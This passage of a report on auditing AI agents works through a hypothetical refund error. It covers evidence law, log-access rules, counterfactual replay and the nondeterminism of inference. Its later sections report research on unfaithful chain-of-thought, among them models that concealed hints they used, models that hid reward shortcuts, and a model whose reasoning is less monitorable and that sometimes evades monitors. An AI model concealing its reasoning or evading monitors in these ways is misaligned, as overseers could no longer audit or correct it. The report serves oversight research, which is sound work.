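American rule-makers have also proposed Rule 707, a test for machine-generated evidence. It would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert, and the evidence is of a kind that would normally need one. The judge could admit it only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which includes sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Public comment on the draft ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and on the normal timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

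The proposed rule would probably affect an agent's conclusions more than its basic log, because a list of payments doesn't usually require an expert. If the retailer offered the agent's assessment that a seller's claims were "94% likely to be fraudulent", a judge applying the rule would ask how the agent reached that figure and how often such figures were right.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

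The British Post Office cases are the best-known example of courts trusting computer records too readily. From 1999, the Post Office required the people who ran its branches, mostly self-employed sub-postmasters, to use Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu. When Horizon reported a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

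English law had changed just as Horizon arrived. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

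A sub-postmaster could in principle rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records, and the defendant often had only a screen showing a loss she couldn't explain. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

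In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters had sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

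The Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose faults also contributed, and the Court of Appeal placed great weight on them. The presumption made those failures more damaging, because the prosecution didn't have to prove that Horizon worked before the defence knew where to look for faults. Better protection of the stored data would not have solved the problem. Fujitsu's witness statements described checksums and digital seals on its archive, which could show that a record hadn't changed since Horizon stored it, but not that a recorded shortfall was real.

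A presumption of reliability is even less appropriate for an agent than for an accounting program, because an agent can handle the same case correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If the retailer accused a seller of fraud based on its agent's records, the seller would need, along with the entries about her own refunds, the model version, the known faults, the agent's error rate and the outcomes of similar complaints, all of which the retailer or the model company holds.

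### Who can demand the records after an incident

An outsider's access to the records depends on their legal powers. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. Public authorities in the EU will be able to demand more where the high-risk rules apply. Article 21 (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to hand over the automatic logs under its control when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives market surveillance authorities full access to the system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have failed to settle the question.

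Article 73 is meant to protect evidence after a serious incident. According to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This wording covers investigations, but it less clearly covers an emergency repair that happens to erase the evidence.

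The Omnibus gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. With some exceptions, the Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It would often supervise an agent that a company builds on its own model, but not the retailer's hiring agent, which runs on a rented model.

The AI Office can make a simple request for information, which a company may refuse, but the company faces a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Office can also issue a binding decision, enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. The European Parliament and Council allow daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover to enforce a binding decision.

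The independent seller has none of these powers. If her contract lets her inspect records, she can do that, or she can sue and ask the court to order disclosure. In an American lawsuit she could also subpoena the payments company or the model company. A European customer can request a copy of his own personal data under the GDPR without suing, but that doesn't entitle him to the whole log.

The AI Office has five years from an infringement to use its new penalty powers, while Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum of only six months for keeping logs. The Office can order a company to retain data for an investigation, but if the first complaint arrives in the seventh month, the logs may already be gone.

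## The difference between recording a decision and explaining it

When a customer's $80 kettle arrived cracked, the refund agent paid back $180, the price of an undamaged mixer in the same order. Suppose an independent seller has to bear that cost and asks the retailer for the reason. Suppose too that the retailer has a complete and accurate log of the run, and that the customer's email said, "Your colleague told me the refund covers the dearest item in the order." The retailer could give at least four answers that people would ordinarily call the reason.

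| What "the reason" means | Possible answer to the seller | What a perfect log contains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that permitted the action | Only refunds above $200 need approval | The rule, its version and the verdict |
| The inputs that changed the outcome | Without the sentence about the colleague, the agent would have refunded $80 | Every input, but nothing to mark the ones that mattered |
| The process inside the model | The calculation that turned the text into a request for $180 | Nothing |
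| The account the model gives | "The customer was promised a refund for the mixer" | The words, as evidence that the model wrote them |

The rule would also have permitted a refund of $80, so it can't explain why the agent paid $180. The inputs come closer to explaining the amount, but Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did and not what it relied on, so the reader has to infer how the inputs led to the refund. They deliberately leave the model's internal states out of their audit requirements. Experiments have found that a model's own account can omit what influenced its answer.

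Before AI agents were common, researchers had developed two ways to make automated decisions accountable without explaining the system's internal process.

### Proving that a fixed rule was applied

Someone whom a computer turns down may wonder whether the operator really used its announced rule or singled her out. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose to settle that doubt with cryptography. They want operators to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, which has four parts:

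- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- If the decision needs random numbers, no interested party controls them.

An operator can prove that a decision follows from a rule and the inputs of a particular case without publishing the rule. It first makes separate cryptographic commitments to the rule, the inputs and the decision. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides its contents, and the operator cannot change them later. The operator then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule and inputs give the committed decision, which discloses none of the three. If a court later orders the operator to reveal the rule, the judge can check it against the commitment.

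Random decisions need a further precaution, because an operator could rerun its program until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues use the example of the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which allots visas by chance. They propose computing all the program's random numbers from one recorded starting value, the seed, and combining values from several sources to make the seed so that the operator can't choose it alone.

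These methods suit the retailer's policy check, which is ordinary code. The retailer could commit to version 14 of its rules before any customer writes in, and later prove to the seller that the check applied the same rules to her case as to everyone else's.

These methods suit the model much less well. The provider could treat the model itself as the rule and commit to its weights, the numbers that training produced. The seller would then know that nobody had swapped in a different model for her case, but she still wouldn't know what the rule was, because nobody ever wrote it down. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that in machine learning, the source code reveals the learning method but not the rule that the system derived from its data. They also concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and large language models are likely to be among them. A retailer that rents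 its model couldn't make the commitment, because it doesn't have the weights.

Randomness causes a deeper problem. Kroll and colleagues point out that if a decision depends on a random value, any outcome that some possible value would produce has to count as valid, however unlikely it is. If a model outputs a request for $180 in one run out of a hundred, that run follows the model's "rule" as faithfully as the other ninety-nine. The proof would succeed even though the seller would be paying for a mixer that nobody broke.

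Defenders of the procedural approach can reply that it was never meant to do more. Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity a baseline and say it doesn't guarantee a good rule. They add that choosing a system nobody can interpret is a design decision, which suggests that the operator should answer for it. The practical lesson for a retailer is to give the model less to decide. If the model only named the damaged item and ordinary code computed the refund, the retailer could at least prove how the amount followed from the item.

 

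### Stating what would have changed the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that an explanation can help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time without describing the system's internal logic, which may involve millions of connected variables. For a refused loan, the explanation could be that the applicant's income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have got the loan.

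"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned a certain result because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another result if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible, which gives what the paper calls the "closest possible world" with a different outcome.

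Such an explanation describes the system rather than the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, even though it has no bearing on the person's honesty. Likewise, the sentence about the colleague could explain the $180 refund even if no colleague ever said such a thing.

A loan model typically takes a list of numbers, so a tester can raise the income and leave the rest alone. An email is harder to vary, because there is no agreed way to measure whether deleting a sentence is a smaller change than replacing "dearest" with "damaged". Keeping everything else the same is also difficult with an agent, because a changed email may lead the model to make a different tool call and receive different results. A language model can also often give different outputs for the same input, so there may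 be no single answer to what it would have done.

Wachter and colleagues address the problem of measurement by not insisting on a single closest world. They say that several counterfactuals may be more informative, chosen for their relevance and for what the person can change. Their definition needs to be amended to account for randomness. The retailer can say how often each result occurs with and without the change, instead of saying what the result would have been.

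Kroll and colleagues, however, regard testing a system from the outside as the least powerful way to understand it, partly because a tester who sees the output change may not know why. Testing can also miss causes when two inputs are each sufficient. If a faulty order record had marked the mixer as damaged, either the record or the email might have been enough to produce the $180 refund. Removing one at a time would then change nothing, and the investigator would wrongly clear both. She can reduce this risk by also removing suspicious inputs in pairs.

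### What a replay needs

An investigator finds counterfactuals for an agent by replay, which means running the model again on a recorded input, either unchanged or with one element altered. She needs to have kept:

- The exact context, meaning every character the model received, in order, including the tool descriptions and any text the provider added. A hash is no use here, because nobody can run a model on a hash.
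- The model version, as a precise identifier. A general product name may point to a different model next month.
- The sampling settings, such as the temperature, any limit on which words the model may choose, and the seed if there is one.
- The tool results as the tools returned them. If the agent looks up the kettle order today, it will find a $180 refund already recorded there.

The replay must use these stored results and have no access to the live payments system, or it will issue real refunds.

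In the simplest replay, which covers a single step, the investigator gives the model everything it had received just before it requested the $180 and records the new output. Replaying the whole run covers more of the agent's behaviour, but the model may take a step it didn't take originally. If it sends the customer a request for a photograph, the log contains no reply, so the investigator can only guess at one.

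A retailer has least control over the model version. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That is enough time to move to a new model, but a seller may raise a dispute eight months later. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, but customers can't run the archived models. A retailer that needs replays years later would have to use a model whose weights it can download and store.

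### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Recording the seed is usually enough to repeat a run of an ordinary program that uses random numbers. In practice, a language model's outputs differ between runs even at a temperature of zero, where it shouldn't need a seed because it always takes the most probable next token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that gives an idea of how much a model's responses to the same request can vary. Researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and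 eight with "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1 from the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines found that the order of calculation varies because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its software uses the fastest order for the size of that batch. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. The same batch always gives the same result, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but once the model has picked a different token, everything it writes afterwards can change.

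If "$80" and "$180" were almost equally likely outputs, the refund could have depended on how busy the provider's server was at that moment, which a retailer's log wouldn't normally include.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting three kinds of operation so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is about 60% longer than the standard software took. The researchers had not put much effort into optimising the fix.

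The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to run models on their own machines, have since added modes of this kind. Commercial services have tended to promise less. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, it promised only to make its best effort at repeatable output. Even with the fix, a different graphics processor or software version can change the result, so a retailer that runs its own model should record which processor and software version it used.

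An exact repeat is useful mainly for checking the log. If the recorded input produces the recorded $180 request again, character for character, the seller has good evidence that the retailer altered neither. To find out which input mattered, the investigator still has to change the inputs and compare the results.

### A counterfactual replay of the $180 refund

Suppose the investigator suspects that the sentence about the colleague influenced the refund request. She takes the context from just before the request and makes a second version without that sentence. She runs each version 50 times with the original model and settings, alternating between them so that any change on the provider's side affects both equally. The model asks for $180 in 45 of the 50 runs with the sentence and in 3 of the 50 without it.

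The rates are 90% and 6%, a difference of 84 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/50 + 0.06 × 0.94/50), or about 0.054, so the usual 95% interval is 0.84 ± 1.96 × 0.054, or 73 to 95 points. That formula is rough when rates are close to 0% or 100%. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for such rates, gives 69 to 91 points. Both intervals make chance an implausible explanation for the difference.

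Deleting the sentence also made the email shorter, so the investigator should run a third copy with a harmless sentence in the same place, such as "Your colleague was very friendly on the phone." If the rate stays near 6%, she can conclude that the content of the original sentence shifts the model's behaviour in this situation.

She can't be certain that the sentence caused the original refund, because some runs without it also end in a request for $180. About 90 of every 100 runs with the sentence end in that request, and at most about six of those 90 would have done so anyway. If the reruns reproduce the original conditions, the odds are therefore at least 14 to 1 that this refund depended on the sentence. That may well be enough to settle a dispute over $180, but it is an inference from other runs, and the original could have been an exception.

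The replay also does not show how the sentence had its effect. The model may have treated it as an instruction or as a report of a promise, or it may have given the mixer more attention because the email mentioned the most expensive item. Any of these could produce 45 requests out of 50. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training and the developer's instructions, contextual factors, such as a misleading email, and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The 50 pairs of runs identify a contextual factor. Running the same email under revised instructions would test a system factor, and might give the retailer a fix even if nobody identified the cognitive error.

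The seller has reason to be wary of a replay the retailer ran alone, since the retailer could try many versions and report only the one that suited it. The precautions Kroll and colleagues recommend for lotteries would help. The retailer could commit in advance to the altered text and the number of runs, or let the seller's expert choose them.

### Legal rights to an explanation

The seller would have to rely on her contract for any of this, because the European rights to an explanation protect people subject to significant decisions. If the retailer's hiring agent rejects someone for a job in France, that applicant has a stronger claim.

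Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, including at least those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the regulation more broadly.

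*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The firm that calculated the score told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient. Another court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

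The Court ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an algorithm alone isn't an intelligible enough explanation, and it may be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling therefore draws on both ways of thinking about accountability, since the firm must describe its procedure and can use a counterfactual to make it understandable. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, the firm must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

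Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. A person who considers that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions a person made based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Because it depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably matter for hiring only from 2 December 2027.

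A good log provides much of what Article 86 requires, since it records the agent's ranking, the recruiter's action and the time between them. If the recruiter confirmed 40 rejections in a minute, the log is also evidence that the decisions were effectively automated, so the GDPR right could also apply.

The log contributes less to the explanation the Court requires, because it shows which personal data the model received but not how the model used them. A retailer that repeated the explanation the model generated would be vouching for a procedure it had never checked. Replay provides firmer evidence. The retailer could remove a two-year career gap from the CV, rerun the model, and report how often the applicant then reached the shortlist. No court has yet decided whether such rates adequately describe the "procedure and principles" of a language model, but they are probably the best a retailer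 can offer when it rents its model and cannot inspect its internals.

To run that replay, the retailer needs the full CV, which data-protection law discourages it from keeping for long, and a model version that the provider may soon retire. The Austrian customer won her first court ruling in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled on what she was owed in February 2025. A retailer that waited that long would have little chance of running the original model, so it should run the replay when the applicant first asks and keep the results.

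## What written reasoning and internal activity show about how a model decided

A replay can't establish whether the model behind the $180 refund took the sentence about the colleague as an instruction or as a report of a promise. To investigate this, someone can look at the text the model wrote before it requested the refund, or at the numbers the model computed while writing. The retailer may be able to get some of the text, but getting the numbers requires someone to run the model on their own machines.

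### How a model produces a chain of thought

A language model writes one token at a time. It passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. The stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the stack again. A chain of thought is the series of tokens the model writes this way before it answers or acts.

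These tokens are part of the calculation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model must therefore use the text as working memory. The refund agent can identify which of two items a customer calls cracked without writing anything down, but it will probably need to write out intermediate amounts to split a voucher, a loyalty credit and a delivery charge across seven items.

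Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning may reveal what the model is doing. The model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it may do so on easier tasks out of habit, though later training could weaken that habit.

Written reasoning can also be revealing because of how reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, are usually trained. Developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. The reasoning can then contain statements that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, unless the developer also trains the model against a monitor that reads the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A record like the second would help a retailer investigating a hidden instruction.

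Even an accurate chain of thought is incomplete, because it doesn't contain the arithmetic that selected each word. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built a chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

### What customers receive

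The retailer may never see the text. Under the main providers' 2025 developer documentation, a customer received one of three things:

| Provider | What the customer received in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request, and an encrypted block to send back with the next request |
| Anthropic | Full text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet; usually a summary from the Claude 4 models, with the full text in encrypted form |
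| Google | A summary on request, and an encrypted signature to send back |
| Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen | The full text |

Providers change these arrangements with new models, so the retailer should look at what its own model returns today.

According to Anthropic's documentation, reasoning summaries were written by a different model from the one the company's customer had chosen. Suppose the refund agent's model wrote, "The customer says a colleague promised the most expensive item, so I'll refund the mixer." A summary might read, "Determined the refund amount from the order and the customer's message." Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits the claimed promise, which the seller cares about.

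An encrypted block lets the provider restore the model's reasoning on the next pass through the loop. The retailer can store and hash the block, but only the provider can read it. Whether the provider would decrypt an old block for a dispute depends on its terms, and it can do so only if it still has the keys.

Providers restrict even specialists' access to models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could see the chain of thought on two of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had no such access to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

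### Hints that models used and did not mention

An explanation is faithful if it describes the factors that produced the output. Researchers can't observe those factors directly, so they introduce one by adding a hint to a question. They check that the hint changes the model's answer, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biases to prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which were not trained as reasoning models. In one version, the right answer was always "(A)" in the worked examples before the question. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers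 reviewed mentioned the bias.

Reasoning models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer left in the question's metadata, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Because models sometimes switch answers at random, the researchers adjusted the scores for switches the hint probably hadn't caused.

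Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For the hints that raised concerns about misuse, such as the one involving unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models were less faithful on harder questions. The unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn its reward through a shortcut they had planted. The model learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

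The sentence about the colleague in the customer's email is much like one of these hints, because it is short, the model can take it in at once, and it points to an answer. If the model mentioned it only as often as Claude mentioned the hints, its written reasoning would omit the sentence in three out of four cases where it had caused the refund.

Several critics think researchers have read too much into such results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model isn't necessarily unfaithful when it fails to mention a hint, since nobody should expect its internal computation to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. Another critique, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, reads the 2023 experiment as refuting only the naive view that the question affects the answer solely through the written text. Both objections limit what the experiments prove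 about the models' honesty, but the seller who wants to know what caused the refund still won't find it in the text, whatever the reason for the omission.

The tests are also getting harder to run. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to examine. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that newer models have not made the method useless.

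Models' written reasoning can also be unfaithful when there are no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests this with ordinary questions. For example, a model might be asked whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the names reversed. If it answers yes both times, with a fluent argument for each, it can't have reached both answers through its arguments. Reasoning models were again more faithful, but not entirely so.

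### When the model has to write its reasoning down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) seems at first to contradict Chen and colleagues. METR repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got the same results within the margin of error, and then changed the design:

1. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which a model can't easily guess. It kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts.
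2. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy one stated the answer. A harder one might give the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002.
3. It measured how well the model could solve each clue without writing anything, and kept the clues that the model could reliably solve when it was allowed to write.
4. It used a special prompt to make the model use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

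A correct answer then had to come from the clue. METR looked at 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and it thinks it may have mislabelled those.

This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. In one of METR's examples, a model claims to have seen a multiplication in a dream, then carries out the calculation from the clue. Under Anthropic's test, that text would be unfaithful because the model lied about its source. METR considers it faithful in a relaxed sense because it includes every major step. Under the strict test, the models METR tested were unreliable even on complex clues.

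METR also tested whether a reader could tell that something was wrong. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was trivial, it caught about 99% of the runs that used it.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks and measures differ. The three Anthropic clues that METR copied were trivial for every model it tested, so the models had no need to write about them. METR's harder clues required the models to write out their working. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model acknowledged the clue, while METR's detector needed only signs that the model hadn't really solved the problem.

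The Anthropic results are a better guide to the $180 refund than METR's, because the model could follow the sentence about the colleague without writing out any steps. METR's detector presumably did so well on trivial clues because the problems were very hard, so a model that reached the answer without solving the problem left an obvious gap in its written reasoning. The reasoning for a refund would show no such gap, since justifying $180 takes no more argument than justifying $80.

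METR's finding has limits even in the cases it covers. METR worried that the prompt that made models use the clues might also have made them mention the clues more often, though the results held up under modest attempts to make the models obscure their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found exceptions in two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B. On some multiple-choice questions, these models gave the hinted answer only when they could write out their reasoning, yet that reasoning did not fully reveal the hint's role, and monitoring it was imperfect.

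### Measuring whether a reader could tell

Nobody can check a whole chain of thought against the computation behind it, so researchers increasingly settle for measuring monitorability, which is how well a reader of the model's text or actions can predict a property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier work in which a model could seem faithful but still be hard to monitor because it had left out key factors.

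OpenAI researchers proposed a score called g-mean² in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). It measures how well a second model, the monitor, can read the record and answer a question about what the first model did. The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate (also described in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). If a monitor flags 80% of the refund agent's wrong refunds and clears 95% of the correct ones, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every refund scores 0, because it clears none of the correct ones.

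The OpenAI tests take three forms. In the first, the researchers change the model's input and check whether the monitor detects the effect, as in the hint experiments. In the second, the monitor tries to identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the third, it tries to predict a property of the output, such as an attempt to cheat on a coding task. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. A retailer could reasonably use that extra computation for its largest refunds.

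Scores from different papers aren't interchangeable. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of affected cases that the monitor flags by a figure for how much of the result the intervention caused, and caps the score at 1. This corrects for results that would have occurred anyway, but it doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 1. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to grade the reasoning text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Frontier models scored highly on both. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, caution that their method measures a model's default behaviour and can't replace tests on models that are trying to evade detection.

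A detector can have a high score and still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. METR's detector would score about 0.96. Suppose it performed equally well on the refund agent, and a misleading sentence affected 200 of the 20,000 runs in 28 days. It would catch about 199 of the affected runs and wrongly flag about 750 others, so nearly four in five flags would be false.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

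Monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought.

According to the system card, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, whether the monitor could read only the chain of thought or everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths.

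The gap remained in two kinds of test. In one, health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained a rationale that appeared unrelated to it. A rationale like this would mislead someone investigating the refund, who might read a careful argument for paying $180 with no mention of the colleague.

Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and answers also did better overall on Astra than on Sol. Part of that improvement is real, but OpenAI attributes some of it to flaws in the tests. An auditor should keep both the agent's reasoning and its message to the customer, because either may contain an admission missing from the other.

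Astra also has more control over the form of its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Researchers asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in that reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The more a model can shape its written reasoning, the less an auditor can assume that the text is an unguarded by-product of the computation. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but probably only on tasks it could do without written reasoning.

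OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, but it had little reason to exaggerate a result that reflects badly on the product. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. These findings are compatible, because a model may misbehave less often but leave less evidence when it does. If a retailer moved from Sol to Astra, its log would have the same fields, but the reasoning text in them would be weaker evidence.

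### Whether Astra reasons outside its text

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. A looped model sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next token. If a block of ten layers runs four times, the model performs 40 layers' worth of computation without writing anything down. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* so that it could compute for longer without producing more text.

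According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to share more about the architecture later. The reports are therefore probably right that Astra uses some recurrent depth, but they don't establish how much. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three to four loops, based on remarks by Pachocki.

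Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, points out that looping a model doesn't suppress its visible chain of thought. Every language model computes between tokens. Looping adds to that computation, as using a larger model would, so the model may need to write less of its reasoning.

Astra does seem to do more than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI notes that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task it can do with no chain of thought. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports an informal test of silent arithmetic in which Astra handled problems about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, though the author doesn't regard this as proof of anything by itself.

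It is less clear whether the architecture caused the decline in monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its text, and links that increase to the model's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning. But looping is one way to give a model that ability, so the two explanations may overlap, and nobody outside OpenAI has the information to separate them.

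Many of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about its successors. If other companies adopt the method and extend it, future models may need to write very little. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on reading the agents' chains of thought. If the agents had written nothing, Wijk and colleagues could have reported what the agents did but would have had much less evidence of why.

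### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

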